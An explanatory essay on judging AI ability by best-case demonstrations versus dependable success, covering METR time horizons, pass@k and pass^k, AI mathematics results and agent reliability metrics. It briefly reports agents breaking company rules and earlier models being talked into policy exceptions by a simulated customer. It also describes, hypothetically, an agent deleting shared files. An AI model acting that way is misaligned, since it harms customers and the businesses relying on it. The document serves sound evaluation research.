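# Best-case demonstrations and dependable success as standards for judging what AI can do

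## The two standards and the dispute between them

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that attempts the same task ten times may succeed seven times and fail three times. Whether it "can do" the task therefore depends on how much success is required. Some people say a system can do a task once it has done it at all, however many attempts that took. Others say so only when the system succeeds nearly every time under ordinary conditions. Arguments about the pace of AI progress often arise because people apply these different standards to the same test results.

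One example is an exchange in May 2026 about a graph on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, updates from time to time. The graph shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate. The best-known version uses a rate of 50 percent. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs, and AI agents typically work several times faster when they succeed. On May 8, METR added an early result of 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

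The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph, so that nobody could now measure the limits of AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the claims made for language models, replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50 percent is a low bar. He accepted that Mythos could complete METR's tasks at that rate, but argued that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement if the standard is 80 percent success, and more if it is 95 percent. Marcus argued that reliability has been the key problem with generative AI, and that a graph drawn at 50 percent does not address it at all. He added that the tasks all come from software development, so a long time horizon on them does not prove general intelligence.

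Wildeford and Marcus were partly talking about different things. Wildeford was worried about the measurement itself, and METR's own warning supports him, since the tasks had become too short to measure the model at 50 percent success. Marcus objected to the success threshold, and he was right that a higher one changes the picture a great deal. *METR Time Horizon 2.0*, a satirical post that applies METR's method to Microsoft Excel, cites a figure of about 3 hours for Mythos at 80 percent. But "at all" goes too far, because METR draws its 50 and 80 percent lines from the same attempts, and the two have risen in much the same way. METR's paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. METR has no measurement at 99 percent, which would require many more tasks, and very short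 ones. It expects the trend there to look similar, but Marcus has a fair point in asking for the data.

The dispute continued in November 2026. By then METR had added far longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models remained weaker at work that calls for judgment: METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A day after the update, the writer Ramez Naam renewed the objection about the success threshold. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that, at 80 percent success, estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long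 as the time horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

### Agents, attempts and success rates

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run programs, read files, observe the results and choose its next step. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, defines most of the other terms used here. A task is a single test with defined inputs and a defined criterion for success. Each try at a task is an attempt (Anthropic writes "trial"). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare systems. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, on one task or averaged over a set of tasks. A model that averages 50 percent may succeed half the time on every task, or it may always complete half the tasks and never complete the others.

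Results vary between attempts at the same task because a language model generates text partly at random, and a small early mistake in a long task can spoil the later work that depends on it. METR therefore runs each task six times.

A person, an automatic test or a proof checker also has to verify each attempt, which means checking whether its output is correct. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Even a careful criterion can give the wrong result. In one benchmark task about booking a flight, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a better solution for the customer through a loophole in the airline's policy, but the attempt counted as a failure under the criterion as written.

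### What a signpost is for

A capability signpost is an observable result that people agree in advance would count for or against a view about where AI is heading. Signposts are meant to help people who disagree find out early who is right.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan looked for results that could test their opposing views. Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, thought that dangerous capabilities might emerge within a few years and with little warning. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expected AI to spread gradually, over decades. He thought ordinary forecasting questions were too narrow to test a whole worldview, so he proposed collecting many indicators and judging which outlook they fit. Cotra suggested some, including a small team building an agent that was reliable enough for shopping or planning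 a wedding but too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said this would be very convincing. A general personal assistant that could send emails and book flights, and that worked well enough for people to want it, would also change his mind considerably. Both examples require dependable performance rather than a single success, such as a video of an agent booking one flight.

A signpost should include a success rate, as one of Cotra's forecasts shows. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours at 50 percent success by the end of the year. In March, Cotra (2026) conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. By May, Mythos had reached at least 16. If Cotra had written only that AI would "do 24-hour tasks",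 one reader could have seen the May result as nearly meeting the forecast, while another, looking at the 3-hour horizon at 80 percent success, could have seen it as falling far short. Stating the rate removes that ambiguity, but the forecast is still hard to check because the measurements are very imprecise. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

### One system, two verdicts

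A best-case demonstration is the best result a system has produced, however many attempts it took. Dependable success means succeeding on nearly every attempt, under ordinary conditions, without someone picking out the good results.

Two measures quantify the contrast. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Researchers first used it for code generation, where automatic tests can identify a working program among broken ones. Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *τ-bench* for jobs like customer service, where an agent has to handle the same request correctly for every customer who makes it.

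Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of success and that no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds in every other case. All k succeed with probability p multiplied by itself k times. Hence:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If a system has a 50 percent chance of success on each of five independent attempts, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 32, so pass@5, the chance of at least one success, is 97 percent. The chance that all five succeed, pass^5, is also 1 in 32, or 3 percent. The two measures therefore support opposite answers to whether the same system can do the task. To reach 97 percent on pass^5, it would have to succeed on 99.4 percent of single attempts.

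The measures are also useful for comparing different systems. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, pass^5 rises from 3 percent to 33, while pass@5 rises only from 97 percent to just under 100, so pass@5 barely distinguishes systems that already succeed fairly often. For systems that succeed one time in fifty, pass^k is practically zero, and only pass@k will show an improvement.

METR's 50 percent line falls between a peak demonstration and a test of reliability, which may be why each side could read so much into it. A system that succeeds half the time will almost surely both produce something impressive and fail at least once within a few attempts. A peak demonstration is usually less informative than METR's figure, because people often don't report the number of attempts or the elicitation, meaning the effort put into getting the best performance out of a system through prompts, tools, computing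 budget and repeated attempts.

### The case for each standard

The argument for taking peak demonstrations seriously is that a first success shows that something is possible, and routine success has often followed soon after. According to Anthropic, language models went from 40 percent to over 80 percent in a single year on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. METR's chart shows a similar change. In August 2025 the leading model was OpenAI's GPT-5, whose time horizons *tdko's Shortform* gives as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. Nine months later, Mythos had a horizon of about 3 hours at 80 percent. Someone who dismissed GPT-5's performance on two-hour tasks as unreliable would have been right about GPT-5 but poorly placed to expect Mythos. Cotra suspects that unreliability reflects one or two missing abilities, above all noticing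 and correcting one's own errors, and that a model which acquired them might become reliable quickly instead of improving bit by bit.

The case against best-case demonstrations is that a selected success hides the failures, which determine whether anyone can rely on the system. Marc Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, illustrates this in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* with a twenty-sided die. If a roll of 20 counts as a pass, the die has a pass@100 of 99.4 percent, though it rolls a 20 only 5 percent of the time. Brooker observes that if an agent works in one attempt out of ten, its users conclude that the product is junk. Their work also tends to have several steps that must all succeed, so the p^k calculation applies. He does accept pass@k for simple tasks with reliable checking and no human in the loop, where extra attempts are an easy way to get a better result. A good demonstration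 also doesn't guarantee that reliability will follow soon. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Zabihi (2025), named self-driving as a case where "the demo is very easy, but the product is very hard". Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found only small improvements in overall reliability over 24 months in which accuracy climbed steadily.

The Princeton result and METR's rising 80 percent line seem to conflict because the two groups measure different things. METR measures how often a model succeeds on tasks of a given length. Princeton's researchers also measure whether an agent behaves the same way from run to run, whether it can handle rephrased instructions, and whether it can tell which tasks it will fail. A model can get better at METR's tasks while improving slowly on those other qualities, and someone deciding whether to leave it unattended would want to know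 about both.

### Economic impact and danger

Cotra described her disagreement with Narayanan using the distinction in logic between universal statements, which are about every case, and existential statements, which say that there is at least one. The claim that AI has replaced people in every job is universal, and the most conservative adopters, in fields such as medicine and law, will delay the point at which it becomes true. Cotra was thinking about the existential question of where the first explosive consequences might occur, especially from illegitimate uses that neither regulation nor customers' preferences restrain. Pass^k and pass@k differ in the same way, since pass^k requires every attempt to succeed and pass@k requires at least one success.

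Economic impact and danger probably each require dependable success in some cases and only occasional success in others. A reader commenting on Marcus's essay pointed out that a system that succeeds half the time can transform the work of a researcher who checks each result and keeps the good ones, but would be a disaster if its output went straight to customers. Some harmful projects need only one successful attempt, while others require many steps in a row, in which case the attacker's chance of success also falls as p^k. How dependable AI must be before it changes the economy is therefore a separate question from how dependable it must be before it is dangerous.

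## What a single success shows

People who cite a best-case demonstration as proof of an ability argue that the system can do X because it did X, it did not do so by luck, and the people running it did not supply X themselves. Any of these three premises can turn out to be false, and even when all are true, the conclusion depends on what "can" means.

### Testing the premises

A three-digit combination lock has 1,000 possible codes. Suppose a robot enters one at random and the lock opens. This success doesn't show that the robot can open locks in general, because it will almost certainly fail on the next one. If 1,000 people each tried this once with their own robot, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one of them could film a success.

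People call a success lucky either because the system usually fails or because guessing would have done just as well. Only the first reason would apply to a language model that finds a valid ten-page proof once in 100 attempts, since a random string of symbols practically never amounts to a proof. On a multiple-choice question with four options, the same success rate would be much worse than guessing. A rare success is therefore better evidence of ability when the output is long and could have gone wrong in many places.

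The lock also shows why people have to say what they mean by "the system". A robot that enters every code from 000 to 999 will open every lock of this kind, although only one code works on each lock. Likewise, suppose a language model succeeds at a task in 1 percent of independent attempts. If it is combined with software that runs it 460 times and a checker that recognizes a correct result, the combination will succeed 99 percent of the time. Whether "the model" can do the task then depends on whether the software and the checker count as part of it.

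Even a repeatable success can show less than it seems to. A model that reproduces a proof from its training text will do so again, but it has recalled the proof rather than found it. First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, therefore used ten research problems with unpublished solutions. A model may also find its own answer by a method that the problem's author did not mean to test. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, about a benchmark of very hard mathematics, reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved two problems by the combinatorialist Jay Pantone. He accepted the solutions as valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. The solutions are therefore weak evidence that the model could do the mathematics he had in mind.

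Expert steering is harder to detect. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI thought at least five of its ten First Proof attempts were probably correct, after losing confidence in another. Its researchers had sometimes prompted the model to refine or clarify its reasoning, and had used exchanges with ChatGPT to check the proofs. The Sociable quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as conceding that the method "leaves a lot to be desired". The five proofs are evidence about the model and its users together. To learn about the model alone, someone would have to repeat the run without the extra prompts, or with prompts from a person who couldn't tell a good argument from a bad one.

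A selected result is as genuine as any other, but it is a worse guide to what will happen next time. OpenAI described the results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) as a selection. The developer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that the company had not disclosed how many problems it had paid to attempt without solving them. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, confirmed that the company had tried other major problems and failed. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumor that the company had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions, which would be a success rate of 2 percent.

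In October OpenAI disclosed that its model had tried about 4,000 problems, and it released results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6 percent of the problems tried. The paper contrasts the October release with a 45 percent rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Such rates are hard to compare because each depends on which problems someone chose to include. They also don't show whether the model would solve the same problem again on a second run.

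### What it takes to have an ability

Suppose all the premises hold, and a system does something 1 time in 100, without help and not just by guessing. Philosophers disagree about whether the system has the ability to do it.

Anthony Kenny, in *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975), describes a hopeless darts player who hits the bull's-eye once in a lifetime. Kenny denies that this player has the ability to hit it, because the player cannot do it again. On that view, 1 success in 100 is not enough. Alfred Mele, in *Agents' Abilities* (2003), also allows for a weaker kind of ability. On his account, anyone who does something had the "simple" ability to do it at that moment, while the ability to do it intentionally takes more control. A best-case demonstration by itself establishes only the simple ability.

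In *Agents' Abilities* (2020), Romy Jaster argues that an agent has an ability if it succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which it intends to, with the context determining what is high enough. Three hits in ten is excellent for a baseball batter, but a pilot who landed safely that rarely would not count as able to land a plane. Similarly, one success in 100 attempts might be enough for drug discovery but useless for court interpreting. On this account, two people who disagree about whether a system "can" do a task may both be right if they have different uses in mind.

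Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin apply this literature to AI in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). They propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. It is unclear what trying means for a model, so much of their work is finding a testable substitute. Suppose a model succeeds 1 time in 100 with a vague prompt and 95 times in 100 with a clear one. On their account it plausibly has the capability, because the vague prompt didn't properly direct it to the task. If no fair way of directing the model gets it above 1 in 100, it lacks the capability, even though it has occasionally succeeded.

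Chaz Firestone's *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020) draws on an old distinction in cognitive science between what a system knows and what it does on a given occasion. People who know a language still garble sentences when they are tired. Firestone argues that a machine's failures, too, may come from superficial limits on its performance, so researchers have to design comparisons that are fair to it. If a system succeeds 1 time in 100, someone therefore has to read the failures as well as count them. The one success is a better guide to what the system knows than the failures are if those were 99 correct solutions cut off by a length limit, but a worse guide if they were 99 different kinds of nonsense.

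Machine learning researchers tend to define capability by how often a model succeeds. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) sorts tasks by the model's chance of success, from practically zero to above a threshold meant to distinguish stable capability from lucky guesses. A task with a 1 in 100 chance would normally fall between these extremes, in the group that the paper treats as the frontier of the model's learning. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a consistent pattern across groups of similar test items, so no single result establishes it. Because these accounts give answers ranging from yes to no for the same system, its success rate is usually more informative than the word "can".

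### Successes that nobody needs to repeat

For some tasks, it hardly matters how the system succeeded, because anyone can check the product and nobody needs it twice. A mathematical proof is the clearest case. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small trusted program, tests every step against fixed logical rules. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that if the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms regardless of how anyone found the proof. A proof from the thousandth attempt is therefore as good as one from the first. Luck, selection and expert help don't affect whether the theorem is true, but they still matter for judging whether the system could prove another.

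People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the theorem. The blog post *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) warns that Lean might otherwise verify a different theorem. Many AI results also lack a Lean certificate. Leech and colleagues found that 42 percent of OpenAI's October results had a complete one, and that OpenAI had withdrawn 3 proofs and repaired 14 within days of the release.

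The October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and this one did have a Lean certificate. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture, roughly, as the claim that a problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is acceptable. The model had evidently not copied the proof. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years, told Aaronson that it "invents a completely new bizarre code" (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026). She also found the paper so badly written that she needed AI help to read it.

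OpenAI's disclosures about effort and human help cover the release as a whole. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing for an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. These figures leave out the failures. OpenAI tried 11 problems for each result it released, so if an unsuccessful attempt cost about as much as a successful one, it spent perhaps $1,000 to $11,000 per result. That is still far less than the millions of dollars in computing it spent in September on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the behavior of fluids, using 10,000 agents.

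The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November depended much more on a person. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude between October 6 and November 16, according to Maier's timeline. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting toward one where two ideas might work together, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He credits Claude with the decisive idea and admits he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. The proof is therefore evidence of what Claude can do with an expert number theorist, but it is hard to say how Claude would have done alone. The cost is also unknown because Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used, according to Grey Enlightenment's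 *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026).

None of this affects the theorem. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, which experts had vetted.

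The Riemann proof is also hard to explain as the selection of an easy problem. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, on this point. After earlier results, Yudkowsky writes, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easier for it, but people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. This answers the worry about selection well, but it doesn't show how much Claude contributed to the proof and how much Alpöge did.

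### What repeated attempts bring out

If rare successes reflect something real about a model, more attempts should produce more of them. Bradley Brown and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) by running models up to 10,000 times per problem and recording the share of problems solved at least once (pass@k averaged over a benchmark). On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, one of DeepSeek's coding models solved 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. At the time, the best single-attempt result from any system was 43 percent. Without automatic tests to identify correct answers, methods for selecting them, such as a majority vote, stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

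Extra attempts can also stop solving new problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* pooled many runs of several models, including 32 of GPT-5. Together, the runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57 percent. Epoch AI grouped the runs, mostly by model, and 140 of the 165 problems were solved in at least two groups, so models from different developers could mostly solve the same problems. Epoch AI did not expect further repetition to bring the total to 70 percent. That limit applied to the models of the time, and repeated sampling could not show the limit for later models.

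In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, developers reward a model for correct answers. This may give the model new abilities or only make it use existing ones more reliably. Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models solved more with many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had mostly made the models more likely to find solutions they could already reach.

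Other researchers dispute this. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) argued that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right number by wrong reasoning, much as the robot opens its lock. When they counted only attempts whose reasoning was also correct, the trained model stayed ahead of the original at every number of attempts. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for longer and found that it could solve some tasks the original model never solved, however many attempts the original had.

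The difference between gaining an ability and becoming more dependable at it may be smaller than it sounds. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time. On average, it will solve the problem once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95 percent, it will solve the problem about 60 percent of the time. The training has only made each step more dependable, yet the model has gone from almost never solving the problem to solving it more often than not. Rare successes are also worth taking seriously as a sign of what is coming because reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reward, and even a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts provides them.

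### Why failures are weaker evidence

One success refutes the claim that a system cannot do something, but a failure does not prove that claim, because the system may have failed for other reasons. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* lists several, such as an accident of text generation, an ambiguous question or software that misreads the answer. Poor elicitation can also cause a failure. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts how OpenAI's o3-mini did less well in an ordinary chat window than the company's announced score had led people to expect. This may be partly because OpenAI gave its models tools, more time to think and, in some experiments, several tries.

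Repeated failures limit how high a system's success rate is likely to be, provided the attempts are alike. If a system's chance of success were 1 percent, 300 independent attempts would all fail only about 5 percent of the time, so 300 failures in a row are decent evidence that the true rate is lower. But that evidence applies to the particular prompt, tools and computing budget used. When Noam Brown acknowledged OpenAI's failures in August, he added that the company had not spent much on each problem and could use far more computing power. He also regretted that it had not yet solved any of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. A month later, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, Navier–Stokes. Elicitation may not fully explain the change, since the model may also have improved, but anyone who took the August failures to mean that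 such problems were years away was badly wrong. Forecasters also misjudged the Riemann hypothesis. According to Yudkowsky, a week before Alpöge announced a solution, they still expected one in 2035.

Skeptics reply, with good reason, that if people can blame every failure on poor elicitation, no result could ever show that a system is unable to do a task. A claim that no failure can refute predicts very little. Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that no finite number of observations can refute a bare statement that something exists. A customer who hears only that an agent "can" book flights does not know whether to expect a booking on the first attempt or the thousandth. Failure is also much better evidence of inability after a developer's own engineers have spent months on prompts and tools than after one user has spent an afternoon in a chat window. But skeptics make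 their own claim impossible to refute if they say that AI cannot do real mathematics and then decide that each new proof was not real mathematics.

People who believe a system has an ability can answer the skeptics' objection by stating how much effort they allow. Someone might predict that a model will solve at least one of ten named problems within 1,000 attempts at each, for under $10,000 and without expert help. This is still a claim about best-case performance, but failure on all 10,000 attempts would refute it.

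## What dependable success means and how it is measured

A claim of dependable success needs to specify more than how many attempts the agent gets, because an agent can be undependable in several ways that a single success rate doesn't distinguish.

### One average, several kinds of agent

GPT-5 succeeds roughly half the time on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, but its success rate differs widely from task to task. METR reports that it succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

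Suppose that it succeeds half the time on the tasks where its results vary. In five independent attempts at each task, it would succeed at least once on 66 percent of all the tasks, which is the third it always completes plus 31 out of every 32 tasks in the varying third. It would succeed all five times on 34 percent, which is the third it always completes plus 1 in 32 of the varying third. Two simpler agents with the same average would do very differently:

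| How the agent averages 50 percent | At least one success in five (pass@5) | Five successes in five (pass^5) |
|---|---|---|
| It always completes half the tasks and never completes the other half | 50% | 50% |
| It always completes a third, never completes a third, and completes the rest half the time | 66% | 34% |
| It completes every task half the time | 97% | 3% |

An agent that always completes the same half of its tasks is easy to use, because its user can learn which tasks those are and give the rest to someone else. If the agent instead has a 50% chance of completing each task, the user can't divide the work that way, and someone has to check every result.

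The range of possible pass^5 scores narrows as the average success rate rises. With an average of 90 percent, pass^5 can be anywhere from 59 to 90 percent, depending on how the failures are spread across tasks. With an average of 99 percent, it is between 95 and 99 percent.

"Always" also overstates dependability, because METR runs each task only six times. An agent with a 90 percent chance of success on a task will succeed six times in a row 53 percent of the time. With more attempts, GPT-5 would probably fail occasionally on some of the tasks it "always" completed, and its true pass^5 may be somewhat below 34 percent. It might also complete a few of the "never" tasks.

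### What people mean by "reliable"

Calling an agent reliable can mean that it has a high success rate, gets the same outcome each time it repeats a task, does equally well when the wording or the tools change, can predict its own errors, or does little damage when it fails. An agent can have some of these qualities without the others.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of how an agent can be reliable in one respect but not in another. An airline's agent might approve a refund request in three runs and deny the identical request in two. A travel agent might book the right flight for a customer who writes "Friday morning" but search the wrong date for one who writes "Friday AM". If it did this every time, it would be consistent but not robust. Two agents that manage files might each complete 80 percent of their tasks, but one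 occasionally puts a document in the wrong folder while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

Engineers have a stricter definition. To them, reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can apply this to AI agents yet, because the field hasn't agreed on what counts as a failure, what mix of requests an agent will face or what conditions it will work in. They instead drew on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power to define twelve metrics in four groups:

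| Group | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of the same task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same types of action equally often |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How little the cost, time and computing vary between runs |
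| Robustness | Faults | The share of normal accuracy that remains when tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment | The share that remains when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| Robustness | Prompt | The share that remains when users reword the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often the agent is more confident in a success than in a failure |
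| Predictability | Brier score | How close the stated confidence is to the result, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rules |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

All twelve scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. None of them is the success rate, because Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure reliability separately from accuracy, the share of tasks an agent gets right. Reliability in their sense therefore differs from dependable success, which also requires high accuracy.

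Calibration, which is how closely an agent's confidence matches its success rate, is easy to confuse with discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates successes from failures. Suppose an agent completes 70 percent of its tasks and reports 70 percent confidence after each one. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence is useless for deciding which results to check. If it instead reports 95 percent after every success and 30 percent after every failure, its calibration is slightly worse, at 0.88, but someone could find every error by checking only the low-confidence results. Its Brier score, scaled here so that higher is better, rises from 0.79 to 0.97.

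### Repeating the same request

In τ-bench, the 2024 benchmark that introduced pass^k, an agent serves a customer played by a language model. The agent has to follow a company's rules and leave its database in the correct state. Yao and colleagues found that even leading agents of the time, such as those using GPT-4o, completed fewer than half the tasks. When these agents attempted each retail task eight times, they succeeded every time on fewer than a quarter of the tasks.

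A successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecommunications tasks. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that the customer can use tools too, as when someone on the phone to technical support changes settings on their own device. The agent can therefore also fail by losing track of changes it did not make.

Running a task repeatedly is informative only if the scoring is correct. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that does the task correctly is marked as failing every time, and also looks overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, accuracy improved considerably, as did most agents' calibration.

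### How much reliability has improved

The first version of the Princeton study, from February 2026, covered 14 models released over 18 months. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The newest is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. The agents attempted the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that tests general assistants on browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps.

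Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off deliberate randomness in its text generation, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use than in the study. They had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users, and separately changed details such as date formats and data field names. In another test, they gave each tool call a 20 percent chance of failing, mostly through timeouts and server errors. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and they used GPT-4o to check whether the agents had broken any rules.

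In both versions of the study, reliability improved much less than accuracy. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which combines the two benchmarks, shows the gap most clearly. The least accurate agent completes 17 percent of tasks and has an overall reliability score of 0.69, while the most accurate completes 80 percent and scores 0.85. The overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. It leaves out safety because a good average could hide rare but serious failures.

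Most of the difference between those two agents comes from predictability, where they score 0.43 and 0.81. Their consistency scores are closer, at 0.72 and 0.77. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, completes about four times as many tasks as the least accurate agent in the study but is no more consistent. Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model lists consistency scores of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other.

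Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but take them in different orders. They also used very different amounts of computing on identical tasks, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to do a task.

Some models lost a good deal of accuracy when a request was reworded, but most came close to a perfect score when tools failed or data formats changed. The tool-failure test may have been too easy, though. According to the study's pseudocode, the software retries a failed tool call up to three times before passing the error to the agent, and the three retries have a 30, 50 and 70 percent chance of succeeding. All three fail about 10 percent of the time, so an agent would see an error on only about 2 percent of its calls.

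Calibration has improved markedly, but some newer models are now underconfident. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 succeeded on about 75 percent of the tasks where it stated 25 percent confidence. Kirgis, a co-author of the Princeton study, suspects that developers overcorrected for earlier overconfidence. Discrimination has improved less. It has stagnated on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than their predecessors. It has generally risen on τ-bench, but for most models, confidence is still almost no help in deciding which results to trust.

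Rule violations have become rarer. The most common kind is wrong charges and refunds. Kirgis also describes a separate test in which a simulated customer tried to talk an agent into exceptions to company policy. The customer could easily trick earlier models, but the four newest never granted an exception. Some qualities can therefore improve quickly while others hardly improve.

### Objections to the metrics

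The tracker's description of outcome consistency includes a correction. In the first version of the study, an error in the formula gave a score of zero to any task on which the five runs did not all agree. Four outside readers noticed it independently. The corrected formula, where p is the share of runs that succeed, is:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds on all five attempts, or fails on all five, gets an outcome consistency score of 1. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The range of 30 to 75 percent that the researchers first reported is therefore out of date, although they say the general trend still holds.

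Under the corrected formula, an agent's consistency on a hard task drops from 1 to 0 when it goes from never completing the task to completing it half the time. An agent that is rapidly learning to do hard tasks could therefore look no more reliable than before, or even less reliable, without having become worse at anything. Pass^k doesn't have this problem because it rises whenever the chance of success rises, but it mixes consistency with accuracy, which Rabanser and colleagues were trying to keep apart. The drop in consistency is meaningful to someone deciding what to delegate today, since a task the agent never completes is easier to plan around than one it completes half the time. But it is misleading to someone asking whether agents are getting closer to dependable success.

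The formula also measures only whether each run succeeded, not what the agent answered. In 2024, New York City's chatbot for businesses gave different wrong answers to ten journalists who asked it the same question. Rabanser and colleagues cite this as a problem that outcome consistency would have exposed, but ten different wrong answers would get a perfect score because every run failed.

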